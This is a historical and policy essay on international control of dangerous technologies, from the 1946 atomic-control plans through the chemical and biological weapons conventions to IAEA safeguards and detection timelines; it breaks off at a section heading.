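# When International Control of Dangerous Technology Can Work: Verification, Enforcement and Unequal Stockpiles

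## The 1946 attempt at international control of atomic energy

Under international control of a dangerous technology, states accept binding limits on it, and a body above the individual state checks or administers those limits. The phrase comes from the 1940s, when scientists and diplomats applied it to atomic energy. States have since made agreements with some of the same features on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and on environmental hazards. The original attempt ran from 1944 to 1949, with the main negotiations at the United Nations in 1946. It failed, and an arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union followed.

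Any such agreement depends on states keeping it. Verification means gathering and judging evidence of whether they do, and defection means breaking the agreement, secretly or openly. Verification is harder, and defection is harder to deal with, when a technology is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses, because a state can do much of the forbidden work while claiming a lawful purpose. Atomic energy is the standard example, since a reactor whose heat can be used to generate electricity also makes plutonium, which can be used in bombs.

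A dual-use technology also allows breakout, a rapid move from permitted activity to the forbidden capability. Breakout time is how long that move takes. Bernard Baruch, the American negotiator, made an early estimate in a speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He reckoned that another country might need several years to build a bomb from scratch. If it seized a working plant for atomic materials, it might have a bomb in twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

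### From Bohr's warnings to a United Nations commission

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr raised international control of atomic energy with heads of government before anyone had a bomb. He met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt in August, and urged both men to tell the Soviet Union about the American bomb project and open negotiations (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021). In a July 1944 memorandum, he warned Roosevelt of a postwar arms race. He wanted a complete exchange of information and some "guarantee of common security". He did not say how anyone would verify an agreement, in what order states would act, or what would happen to existing weapons and plants.

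Vannevar Bush, who ran the American wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development, and his fellow science administrator, the chemist James B. Conant, wrote to Secretary of War Henry Stimson on 30 September 1944. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they expected the American and British lead to last no more than three or four years, and believed that only international agreements preventing secret research and surprise attack could provide security. They proposed sharing the science freely, keeping only manufacturing and military details secret, and having an international organisation carry out inspections. They also doubted that the United States could monopolise the world's raw materials.

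The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and Nagasaki three days later. Stalin launched a crash programme for a Soviet bomb that same month, as the historian David Holloway notes in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Neither government delayed its bomb programme for the talks on international control that followed.

On 15 November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada issued an Agreed Declaration. They called for international control because atomic weapons were destructive on a new scale, no adequate military defence against them existed, and no single nation could keep a monopoly of them. They asked the United Nations to set up a commission, but also conceded in the declaration that no system of safeguards would by itself stop a nation bent on aggression from making atomic weapons.

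In the same month, Bush gave Secretary of State James F. Byrnes the first plan that was divided into stages. A United Nations agency would begin by spreading scientific information and opening laboratories engaged in basic research. An inspection system would follow, while states gradually exchanged information on raw materials and plants and finally shared the most practical and most secret know-how. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only at the end. State Department officials under Benjamin Cohen and Leo Pasvolsky revised the plan in December and allowed work on one stage to start before the previous one was complete. Byrnes took their version to a conference of foreign ministers in Moscow.

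The Soviet Union joined the effort on 27 December 1945, when its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, and his American and British counterparts, James Byrnes and Ernest Bevin, proposed a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC). The General Assembly created the Commission on 24 January 1946 and asked it for proposals on four subjects: the exchange of basic scientific information, control of atomic energy so that states used it only for peaceful purposes, the elimination of atomic and other weapons of mass destruction from national armaments, and safeguards "by way of inspection and other means". The Commission was to work in separate stages, each building the confidence needed for the next. Its twelve members were the eleven states then on the Security Council plus Canada.

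The Moscow agreement came at about the last moment when such an agreement was easy to reach. Within three months, American newspapers were giving heavy coverage to a Soviet spy ring, the Soviet Union had missed its deadline for withdrawing troops from Iran, and Churchill had given his "Iron Curtain" speech.

### The three plans

Byrnes had meanwhile set up a committee on 7 January under Dean Acheson, his under-secretary, to prepare an American position. The committee gave the study to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency, chaired the group. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory, was the leading scientist, and Chester Barnard, Charles Thomas and Harry Winne came from industry. They first met on 23 January, visited Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, and signed their report on 16 March. By their own account,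 they started far apart and expected only to list alternatives, but ended in full agreement. Byrnes published *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) as a basis for public discussion, stating that it was not policy.

The consultants began with the problem that atomic work for peace and atomic work for bombs are, as Barnard and colleagues wrote, "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". They concluded that inspection alone could not make a ban safe, and proposed instead to take the dangerous work out of national hands. An Atomic Development Authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium in the world, run the mines and refineries, and hold the stockpiles. It would also own and operate the reactors that make plutonium and the plants that separate uranium-235, the other bomb material, including the American works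 at Hanford and Oak Ridge. The authority would research atomic explosives as well, because if its knowledge fell behind, it could not tell which activities were dangerous.

States and private firms would keep the work that the consultants judged safe. Barnard and colleagues included small research reactors, the production of radioactive isotopes and, after some years, power reactors. The Authority would license these activities and lease the fuel for them in "denatured" form, meaning plutonium or uranium treated so that it could not be used in a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that denaturing in this sense is not technically possible, although people believed at the time that it was. Baruch told the UNAEC in June that the public seemed to have overestimated it.

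Under these rules, only the Authority could lawfully mine uranium or build a separation plant, so a state that did either would be in breach whatever purpose it claimed. The consultants expected to need systematic inspection for little besides raw materials, because the Authority's own engineers would see what was happening elsewhere as they ran its plants and visited the licensed ones. The plan also spread plants and stockpiles across countries in a "strategic balance", so that no state would hold most of them if the arrangement collapsed.

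American bombs, plants and secrets would all pass to the Authority or cease to exist, but the consultants, Barnard and colleagues, set no dates. They insisted that control of raw materials come first and left most of the remaining schedule to negotiation. The United States would release information in stages: a limited amount for the talks in the UNAEC, more when the Authority was ready to start, and knowledge of weapons research last. In the letter passing the text to Byrnes (Nuclear Museum copy), Acheson's committee stated plainly that the United States would not have to stop making bombs when it proposed the plan or when the plan took effect. The consultants also listed no penalties. A state that seized the Authority's plants would reveal a "warlike intent", and the consultants left it to other nations to act on that warning, alone or together.

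President Truman appointed Baruch, a financier who had advised presidents since the First World War, to represent the United States in the UNAEC. Baruch did not want merely to present other people's work, and he changed the plan before he presented it on 14 June 1946. He kept the Authority, its sole right to study atomic explosives and its control of dangerous plants, but he loosened the rules on mining. The Authority would bring uranium and thorium under its "dominion", but the form of control would depend on the geology and economics of each deposit. Zaidi and Dafoe take this to mean that private industry would do the mining and refining, under the Authority's inspection or licence.

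Baruch's larger addition was punishment. He asked for penalties, agreed in advance and as immediate and certain as possible, for five offences:

- illegal possession or use of an atomic bomb;
- illegal possession or separation of material fit for one;
- seizure of a plant that belonged to the Authority or worked under its licence;
- wilful interference with the Authority's activities;
- dangerous projects that went beyond a licence or had none.

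Each of the five permanent members of the Security Council (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) can veto the Council's decisions. Baruch wanted this power set aside for atomic violations only, so that no state could use it to escape punishment. He set no date for American disarmament, but said that once the control system was operating effectively and the punishments were in place, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones under the terms of the treaty, and the Authority would have full information on how to produce atomic energy.

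Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June without mentioning Baruch's plan directly. His three-page *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946) would have required states not to use, make or keep atomic weapons, and to destroy their stocks within three months. Zaidi and Dafoe count the three months from the treaty's entry into force, while the Australian Delegation, United Nations, counted them from signature in a cable. Either way, the United States would have had to destroy its arsenal before any control system existed. Each state would also have had to pass laws within six months to punish violations severely, according to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report of the speech, and any country could sign, including non-members of the United Nations.

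Gromyko also proposed that the UNAEC divide its work between two committees. One would arrange the exchange of scientific information, including industrial methods and the sources of raw materials. The other would consider how to prevent harmful uses of atomic energy. The Security Council would oversee both, and its permanent members would keep their veto.

|  | Acheson-Lilienthal Report, March 1946 | Baruch Plan, 14 June 1946 | Gromyko Plan, 19 June 1946 |
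|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of the ban | National ownership of bombs, and all national uranium mining, thorium stockpiling and production of bomb material | National bombs and bomb material, and dangerous work outside the Authority's control | Use, production and possession of atomic weapons |
| Owner of the plants | The Authority, for mines, refineries and production plants; states and firms for licensed safe reactors | The Authority owns or manages dangerous plants and owns the material they make; control of mines varies by deposit | States keep their own |
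| Inspector | The Authority's staff, mainly in the course of running and licensing plants | The Authority, with a right of access | None in June; from November, special bodies within the Security Council system |
| End of American bombs | On a schedule left to negotiation; production may continue at first | After the control system and penalties are in effect | Within three months |
| Punishment | No scheme of penalties; other states respond to the warning | Penalties fixed by treaty, with no veto for a violator | National courts; the Security Council may add sanctions, subject to the veto |

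The Soviet position changed during 1946. On 31 July Gromyko told the UNAEC's control committee that people had misread him if they thought he favoured only national action against violators. The N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reports that he said the Security Council could also impose sanctions, but thought the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection.

In October Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned Molotov that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. Molotov then suggested calling for permanent international control with "special inspection bodies", and Stalin approved this on 9 November. The Wilson Center documents show that Molotov and Stalin paid close attention to the wording, but not that either expected an agreement, and Holloway warns against reading them that way.

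### The vote of December 1946 and the end of the talks

Baruch forced a decision before the end of the year. On 5 December he asked the UNAEC to include his main proposals in its first report, and on 30 December the Commission adopted the report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (1946), Peter Kihss's article in the *New York Herald Tribune*, lists the ten as the United States, Britain, France, China, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands.

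The vote appears to have taken place in the UNAEC, although Zaidi and Dafoe place it in the Security Council and describe the abstentions as an effective veto. The ten votes and two abstentions add up to twelve, the number of UNAEC members. The Council had eleven members, and Canada was not one of them. Kihss, writing on the day, places the vote in the UNAEC, as do Holloway and Williams (2005), in *The Quick and the Dead*. Zaidi and Dafoe are right about the political effect, because the UNAEC could only make recommendations to the Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

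Sources also differ on the date. Williams and OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, both give 31 December. The letter sending the report to the Security Council has that date, according to the United Nations record of a later Council meeting, and this probably explains the error.

Kihss thought the veto over punishments was the only major point still in dispute. There was some reason for optimism, since Gromyko agreed that day that the control and inspection bodies should make everyday decisions by majority vote. But Kihss also reports that Gromyko again demanded an early convention to prohibit atomic weapons. The majority wanted the ban inside a single treaty that also set up the controls, so the two sides still disagreed about whether the ban should come before the controls.

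*The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress (Wu, 1972), traces the slow negotiations that followed. The Security Council did not settle the questions in the first report and referred them back to the UNAEC in March 1947. The UNAEC submitted a second report in September 1947, which also produced no decision. In its third and final report, on 7 May 1948, the negotiators admitted that they had reached a stalemate. The General Assembly pressed them to continue, and the discussions went on until they were suspended in November 1949. Historians at the Department of Energy consider the plan effectively dead by early 1947, and Zaidi and Dafoe think the US government had given up hope by the middle of 1946, around the time that Baruch first spoke.

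By then the American monopoly was over. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, surprising most American intelligence officers and military planners. (Wu dates the test to 23 September, the day Truman announced it.) Bush and Conant's September 1944 estimate of three or four years was about a year too short. The number of atomic bombs had grown from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949. When states created a permanent atomic agency in 1957, the International Atomic Energy Agency, they gave it powers of regulation and oversight but not the ownership of materials that the Authority would have had (Summerscales 2026, *The Race to Nonproliferation*).

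### The limits of the case

The 1946 attempt is a single case, and Zaidi and Dafoe stress that one large shock to the decisions of those years could have led to a different outcome. They advise against using the outcome as the main evidence and instead examine how officials took in information, formed beliefs and made decisions. The conditions were also unusual, because a catastrophic war had just ended, the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown everyone what the weapon did, and governments controlled and paid for the whole technology. A later attempt may have none of these conditions, so the failure of 1946 is weak evidence that international control must fail, and equally weak evidence about which terms would have saved the 1946 attempt.

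The sources also cover the American side better than the Soviet side. American officials left memoranda, drafts and committee papers that let historians follow the plan from Bush's outline of November 1945 to Baruch's speech. For decades, there was little comparable Soviet material. In an interview for the Nuclear Museum, Holloway recalled that when he first wrote about Soviet arms he had only official statements, some opaque military literature and whatever the American government chose to release. Soviet sources began to open up in the late 1980s, and papers from Stalin's personal files have come out since. However, most of the papers in the Wilson Center collection concern the last three months of 1946, when both sides had already taken up their positions. The papers show Stalin and Molotov editing resolutions but contain nothing on how the two men read the Acheson-Lilienthal Report in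 spring 1946, so any claim about what Moscow might have accepted before Baruch spoke needs other evidence.

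## Choosing what to control

An atomic bomb starts as uranium ore. A refinery purifies the ore, and then either a reactor turns some of the uranium into plutonium or a separation plant extracts the rare isotope uranium-235. A weapons laboratory shapes one of these materials into a bomb. States that want to control the weapon have to decide which step to limit, and much of the difficulty of verification and enforcement follows from that decision. Gromyko's proposed convention of June 1946 put the limit at the last step. States would have given up bombs but kept their mines and plants, so a government could legally have done most of the work of making a bomb and broken the treaty only at the end. A limit at the mine gives far more warning, but it affects everyone who wants uranium for power stations or medicine.

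### The case against relying on inspection

The five consultants who drafted the American plan unanimously rejected the popular idea of outlawing the bomb and sending inspectors to check, although they had begun with it. Their report, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is commonly called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

Their first reason was that peaceful and military work overlap. Suppose a treaty allows states to run reactors for heat and power but forbids them to put the plutonium they produce in bombs. The reactor looks much the same in either case, so inspectors learn very little by finding one. They need to know what the owner intends to do with the plutonium, but the owner may not have decided yet, so other states have to rely on a government's word.

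Rivalry makes that promise less reliable. Each government knows that its neighbours could convert their plants to make bombs, and Barnard and colleagues thought this suspicion was a strong motive to start secret work. Even a government that does not want bombs has reason to build up uranium and industrial capacity as a reserve, which is lawful but brings it closer to a bomb. They expected the competition for uranium to be fiercer than the one for oil, partly because rich deposits lay in fewer places.

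The consultants also doubted that inspectors could do the job. No single checkpoint was reliable enough, so inspectors would have to watch every stage on every route from ore to weapon. A gaseous diffusion plant, which separates uranium-235 by forcing uranium gas through fine barriers, would need an estimated 300 inspectors if a state ran it. Besides checking meters, inspectors would have to check where scientists worked and probably what students were doing. Able scientists would not want such jobs, and inspectors who did no research of their own would soon fail to recognise new kinds of plant.

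The consultants did not explain how they reached the figure of 300, and nobody had yet tried international inspection on this scale. But their main point, that inspectors cannot observe intentions, does not depend on the number of inspectors.

The Authority's monopoly was meant to remove that need by making any national mine or plutonium reactor a violation, whatever its purpose. The consultants called the opening of such a mine a "red light". In the chapter on the Authority's functions, which Atomic Archive reproduces, they argued that it is far easier to spot a banned operation than to catch a permitted one breaking the rules. They conceded that a state might hide a single mine or plant. But a secret bomb programme needs the whole chain of mines and plants, and they believed no state could conceal an effort of that size.

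### What the Authority would own

A complete international monopoly of atomic energy would have been simpler still, but the consultants feared that its restrictions would irritate people until the whole scheme lost support (chapter on "safe" and "dangerous" activities, also at Atomic Archive). They also wanted scientists outside the Authority to keep working in the field, so that its own staff did not become isolated.

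They therefore needed a rule for dividing the work. An activity was dangerous if, as it stood or after subtle alterations, it solved one of three problems: obtaining the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, or turning them into a weapon. An activity was safe if, with only light supervision, it could not physically contribute to a bomb, whatever its operators intended.

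The mines, production plants and explosives research that the Authority was to take over all counted as dangerous. The consultants included thorium mines because a state that already had some uranium could use thorium to make more explosive material. The Authority could also plan its mines and plants to make verification easier. It might leave a deposit unmined because the output would be hard to audit, or choose one separation method over another because it was easier to monitor.

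The use of radioactive materials as tracers in science, medicine and industry was the clearest safe case. The consultants also thought that one country could safely run a dozen or more small research reactors. Power reactors, of 100,000 to 1,000,000 kilowatts, were the marginal case. The Authority would approve each design, and the reactor was to have no place where an operator could insert uranium or thorium to make new bomb material. If the Authority suspected secret work at a site its staff had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to the International Court, which could ask the state to let the staff in.

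Under this division, the international Authority would have kept control of roughly half of all atomic power. The safe power reactors needed fuel that only dangerous plants could make, and those plants would generate about one kilowatt for every kilowatt from the safe ones.

The scheme also rested on the scientific judgement that nobody could make an atomic explosive without uranium. Barnard and colleagues considered the fusion of light elements, the process that powers the sun, but thought people might never reproduce it on earth. The United States set off a fusion explosion in 1952. The choice of uranium remained sound despite this mistake, because a hydrogen bomb needs a fission explosion to set it off, which requires uranium or plutonium.

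### Denatured fuel and Baruch's mines

The consultants made a more damaging mistake about the denatured fuel for power reactors. The Authority was to spoil this fuel for bombs by mixing in another isotope of the same element. Isotopes of an element are chemically alike, so a state could not remove the additive by ordinary chemistry. It would have to shut the reactor down, clean the fuel of radioactive waste, separate the isotopes in a special plant and then build a weapons plant. The consultants thought a state that diverted one reactor's material might need two or three years to make a small number of bombs. Time magazine called denaturing the "heart & soul" of the report.

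The idea is roughly right for uranium. If uranium-235 is mixed with enough uranium-238, the common isotope, the mixture will not work in a bomb until someone enriches it again. But uranium-238 turns into plutonium inside a reactor, so this fuel produces new bomb material as it burns.

Adding another isotope to plutonium to make it unusable in bombs does not work. The obvious additive is plutonium-240, which builds up anyway when fuel stays in a reactor for a long time. It constantly gives off neutrons, which can start the chain reaction before the bomb has fully compressed its core. The explosion is then likely to be smaller and less predictable, but it is still nuclear, and the bomb-maker does not need to remove the plutonium-240.

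In 1962 the United States tested a bomb made from what it called reactor-grade plutonium. Jones (2013), in *What Was the Pu-240 Content of the Plutonium...*, notes that the government declassified the test in 1977 and gave more details in 1994, including a yield below 20 kilotons. Analysts still argue about how much plutonium-240 the bomb contained, and therefore how closely its plutonium matched that from ordinary power stations. The test is good evidence that impure plutonium can explode, but weaker evidence of how well the least pure plutonium would perform.

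Some scientists already doubted in 1946 that denaturing was enough. On 9 April, less than two weeks after publishing the consultants' report, the State Department released a statement by twelve scientists from the bomb project, including Oppenheimer and Thomas, who had both signed the report. The scientists wrote that denaturing would in some cases make a bomb much less effective but still possible (text at Atomic Archive). They estimated that a state would need one to three years to build separation plants and process enough material for a significant number of bombs, or only months if it already had the plants. They concluded that denaturing was helpful but that a system relying on it alone would not be safe.

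The case for letting states run power reactors depends on denaturing, though the case for international ownership of mines and production plants does not. Without it, a state with a plutonium-fuelled reactor would have held usable bomb material, and much of the two or three years of warning would have disappeared. The Authority could have kept these reactors for itself, but the plan would then have lost the national and private industry that the consultants hoped would make it bearable. Or it could have let states run them under close guard, which would have brought back the inspection problem that the plan was supposed to avoid.

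If Zaidi and Dafoe are right that Baruch meant to leave mining to private industry, he weakened the plan at the other end of the chain. An unlicensed mine would still be illegal, but finding a mine would no longer be a warning in itself, because some mines outside the Authority would be lawful. Inspectors would have to check whether the mine had a licence and whether all of its ore went where the owner claimed. Baruch would therefore have reintroduced the problem of checking how a lawful business behaves, at the one stage where the consultants already expected to need systematic inspection.

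Baruch's change did limited damage, because ore is useless for bombs without a reactor or a separation plant, and he kept the dangerous plants under the Authority. The change made the earliest warning less clear but left the later ones in place.

### Telling military from civilian use

The consultants dealt with one technology, but in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe ask the same kind of question about weapons in general. They argue that almost every technology is dual-use to some degree, so that label cannot explain why states control some weapons and not others. They use two other properties to explain it.

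Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by the technology's physical features, how much its military and civilian development differ, how states deploy it, and how fast they can convert civilian equipment into weapons. When distinguishability is low, states need more monitoring to detect a violation.

Integration is how widely and deeply armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. It tends to be high when the technology has many uses and each additional unit is cheap. When integration is high, inspectors checking one weapon may learn about many other things, so states have more reason to keep them out.

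Vaynman and Volpe applied these measures to 24 technologies. Some of them changed category over time, which gave 29 cases.

|  | Few uses (low integration) | Many uses (high integration) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | 2 cases: long-range missiles from 1970, early space technology. States reached agreements with few information problems | 16 cases, including warships, aircraft and artillery. Many agreements, which relied on states' own intelligence or on restricted inspections |
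| Hard to tell apart | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Some agreements, with intrusive inspection or a narrow ban | 5 cases: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953, space technology since 1970. One agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last group the "dead zone", because states need intrusive inspection to detect cheating but have too much to lose by letting inspectors in.

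The most useful evidence comes from technologies that changed category. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on long-range missiles. American intelligence had found the main Soviet space launch sites, but the space and missile programmes used the same boosters and launch facilities. The Americans therefore asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the two kinds of rocket had become distinct. Missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had become larger and still flew from well-known launch pads. The United States dropped its request for inspections, and the two sides agreed limits in the SALT talks.

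Satellite photography had also improved by then, and the Soviet Union had caught up in strategic weapons, so distinguishability may not be the only reason the negotiators succeeded. Vaynman and Volpe reply that American intelligence analysts, in a 1971 estimate, told the rockets apart by their design and launch facilities. That explains how analysts could distinguish them, but does not prove that the negotiators succeeded because of it.

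Space technology moved in the opposite direction. In 1967 states agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit without inspections, because American officials thought the Soviets would find it extremely hard to hide one. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also disable it. The Soviets wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted the Shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to prove it, and three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed.

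The talks had stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, and in June of that year the same two governments had signed the SALT II agreement on missiles. Both facts count against the usual explanation for the failure, which is the collapse of détente, the easing of tension between the two powers in the 1970s. The comparison with SALT II is the strongest evidence Vaynman and Volpe offer, because the governments and the year are the same and mainly the technology differs.

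The wider pattern is less conclusive, because Vaynman and Volpe assigned the ratings themselves and their theory makes clear predictions for only seven of the 29 cases. For the other 22 it predicts "modest" prospects, which fits both success and failure. The theory is more informative about what kind of monitoring states accepted when they reached agreements.

States later adopted an approach in which the consultants of 1946 had seen no prospect of security, which allows a check on the consultants' judgment. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them but may enrich uranium and produce plutonium, as long as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can check that the use is peaceful. Vaynman and Volpe argue that states could tolerate the inspectors because nuclear plants are separate from the rest of the economy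 and the armed forces.

The consultants were too pessimistic about whether states would accept intrusive inspection, since many did. But they were right that inspection leaves the plants in national hands, even when inspectors can report that no material is missing. In 1968 the US State Department concluded that the countries with the most developed peaceful programmes would be nearest to a bomb.

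Vaynman and Volpe study finished weapons and the vehicles that carry them, but not components such as microprocessors (a common starting point for proposals to control AI) or the means of production. Negotiators can choose to limit an input instead, and they can use the law to change how easily its military and civilian uses can be told apart. The consultants did both. A national plutonium reactor for power is hard to tell from one for bombs, but if all national plutonium reactors are illegal, inspectors don't need to determine what a reactor is for.

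### Chemical and biological weapons

Because much of the economy depends on the chemical industry, the negotiators of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention put limits on particular chemicals rather than treating every chemical factory as dangerous. They sorted these chemicals into three lists, called schedules. The first contains nerve agents such as sarin and other substances with very few peaceful uses, and a state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. The second covers chemicals that industry uses on a modest scale, and the third covers those it makes in bulk, such as phosgene, a First World War poison gas that is also used to make plastics. States must declare plants that handle more than set amounts, and international inspectors visit those plants.

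The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules list chemicals whose quantities inspectors can measure. A hundred tonnes of sarin is a violation regardless of its owner's stated purpose. Bulk chemicals are harder to police because a lawful plant can make them for civilian or military use. Vaynman and Volpe report that chemical companies also pressed for limits on inspection to protect their trade secrets.

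The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no comparable control point. It bans states from holding microbes or toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification, but it has no list of banned organisms and no inspectors. Compliance therefore depends on purpose, which the consultants of 1946 had not wanted inspectors to have to judge. Quantity is little help, because a small sample of bacteria quickly grows into a large one. Vaccine makers also use much of the same equipment as weapons makers.

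The Soviet Union joined the convention and then broke it on a large scale. Part of its weapons programme operated inside Biopreparat, which passed as a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines. From 1995 negotiators worked on a protocol that would have added declarations and site visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put biodefence work and commercial secrets at risk. Vaynman and Volpe expect both problems in the dead zone. States set up a new working group in December 2022 to revisit compliance and verification, but its members had not agreed on a system by the end of 2024.

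The political scientist Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, attributes the contrast to the weapons' military value. Some powerful states thought chemical and biological weapons were less effective than others they had, so they could accept bans without insisting on strict checks. But they saw chemical weapons as more useful on the battlefield than biological ones, so only the chemical convention has monitoring. Trager explains why states wanted monitoring for chemical weapons, while Vaynman and Volpe explain why it was easier to design. Both explanations could be true, and two treaties are too few to distinguish between them.

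Trager also thinks a ban can work without monitoring, and the Biological Weapons Convention is his example. Only Syria has recently claimed to have biological weapons, and scientists could not openly admit to developing them. He accepts that nobody can know how many states would have built them without the convention.

### A test for control points

These cases suggest that a good control point is scarce, large, slow to build and distinguishable. Scarcity leaves inspectors with few places to watch, and size makes a second one hard to hide. Slow construction gives other states time to respond after they discover it. One of the consultants' requirements was that danger signals come early enough for other nations to act, alone or together (Atomic Archive). Inspectors do not have to judge intentions if the control point is distinguishable, whether by its physical features or because a treaty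 bans every national version.

The separation plants of 1946 met all four conditions. They were enormous, used huge amounts of power and had taken the United States about two years to build at wartime speed, and under the consultants' plan no state could lawfully own one. Uranium ore nearly met the conditions, although only rich deposits are scarce. The ingredients of chemical weapons meet them less well, because industry makes some in bulk and only declarations and measured quantities distinguish lawful from unlawful production. Disease-causing microbes meet none of the conditions.

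A control point can also become less effective as technology changes. The consultants warned that the great size of the Oak Ridge plants was "not a law of nature", and engineers later built gas centrifuges that enrich uranium in much smaller buildings with a fraction of the electricity. Military and civilian space technology became hard to tell apart within about a decade of the first satellites. The consultants proposed that the Authority do its own research and keep moving the line between safe and dangerous work. This assumes that states would let an international body extend its powers whenever the technology changed.

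## Detecting violations

Once states agree on limits, each needs evidence that the others are complying. Most verification systems work in four steps. First, a state declares what it has and where. Second, inspectors check the declaration against what they find at the listed sites. Third, inspectors or other states' intelligence services look for anything the state left out. Finally, someone judges whether the evidence points to compliance, points to a violation, or is too weak to support either conclusion.

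Nuclear safeguards, the most developed example, are the accounting, seals, cameras and inspections that show whether nuclear material has gone to weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies them in states that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons. Such a state has up to two months after its safeguards agreement takes effect to list all its nuclear material. It then reports changes in its stocks month by month and gives the IAEA the design of each plant. Inspectors compare the operators' records with the state's reports, count and measure the material, and check the seals and cameras.

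Inspectors also have to plan for deception. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists several ways to hide a diversion, the removal of material from peaceful use. An operator might exaggerate how much material was discarded as waste, replace real fuel with dummy fuel, or borrow material from another plant until the inspectors have gone. If inspectors find a mismatch that nobody can explain innocently, the Agency investigates. It also treats a refusal to let inspectors in as a warning sign. The Agency reports a conclusion on each state once a year, but accepts that it cannot offer absolute assurance.

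### Correct declarations and complete ones

A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if nothing is missing. Checking correctness is easier, because inspectors know where to go and what they should find. To check completeness, they have to search a whole country, and if they find nothing, they may have looked in the wrong places.

Most of the serious failures have been failures of completeness, meaning that governments left programmes out of their declarations. The Soviet biological weapons programme and Iraq's uranium enrichment programme of the 1980s are both examples. This is to be expected, because a government that wants a bomb has little reason to take material from a store where inspectors count the containers if it can build a plant they don't know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) similarly divides the checking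 of AI agreements into confirming declared uses of computing power and ruling out undeclared ones.

By 1950 the Soviet Union had accepted periodic inspection of atomic plants, but inspectors would normally visit only the plants a state had declared. They could investigate further only if they suspected a violation. In a report reprinted as Physics Today's *Atomic Energy and Foreign Policy* (1950), the State Department objected that inspectors who saw so little would never have grounds for suspicion. The department was defending its own plan, but its objection was sound, and events in Iraq confirmed it forty years later.

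### How much material, and how soon

Inspectors need to know the smallest loss they should be able to detect. The IAEA uses the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material with which it cannot rule out someone making a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium or, for highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), 25 kg of uranium-235. These figures include material lost in processing, so they are larger than the amount in the finished weapon. The plutonium figure applies to almost any mixture of isotopes, including the impure plutonium that the consultants of 1946 had hoped would be useless in bombs.

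Inspectors also have to notice the loss soon enough for other governments to stop the state from building a bomb. Even an accurate report may only help to assign blame if it arrives after the bomb is built. Detection time plus response time therefore has to be shorter than breakout time, the time the state needs to turn diverted material into a bomb. If breakout takes three months and other governments need two months to agree on a response and carry it out, inspectors have one month to report the loss.

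The IAEA estimates how long a state would take to turn each kind of material into metal bomb parts, and its glossary of 2001 also sets "timeliness" goals for noticing a sudden diversion. (The table combines the two.)

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal bomb parts | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
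| The same, as oxides and other compounds | As above | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (about 10 tonnes of natural uranium) | 3–12 months | One year |

The IAEA estimates conversion times cautiously. It assumes that the state already has every facility it needs, has practised the process with substitute materials, and has built and tested the other parts of the bomb. It also leaves out the time needed to transport the material and assemble the weapon.

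Even so, the goals are too slow for the most dangerous material. A well-prepared state that took plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection could finish the bomb parts about three weeks before the next one. Cameras and seals that send data to the Agency's headquarters can narrow this gap, but only if the state allows them. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* also argues that a bomb needs less material than the Agency assumes. If so, inspectors are looking for losses larger than a bomb requires.

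For low-enriched uranium the goals are more reasonable, because a state would have to enrich it further in a plant that is hard to hide. The Agency may also accept slower detection in a country where it has found no sign of undeclared activities, because a state with no secret plant to process diverted material would need longer to make a bomb. The timetable therefore depends on the Agency's judgement of whether the state has declared all its nuclear activities.

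### What a random check can find

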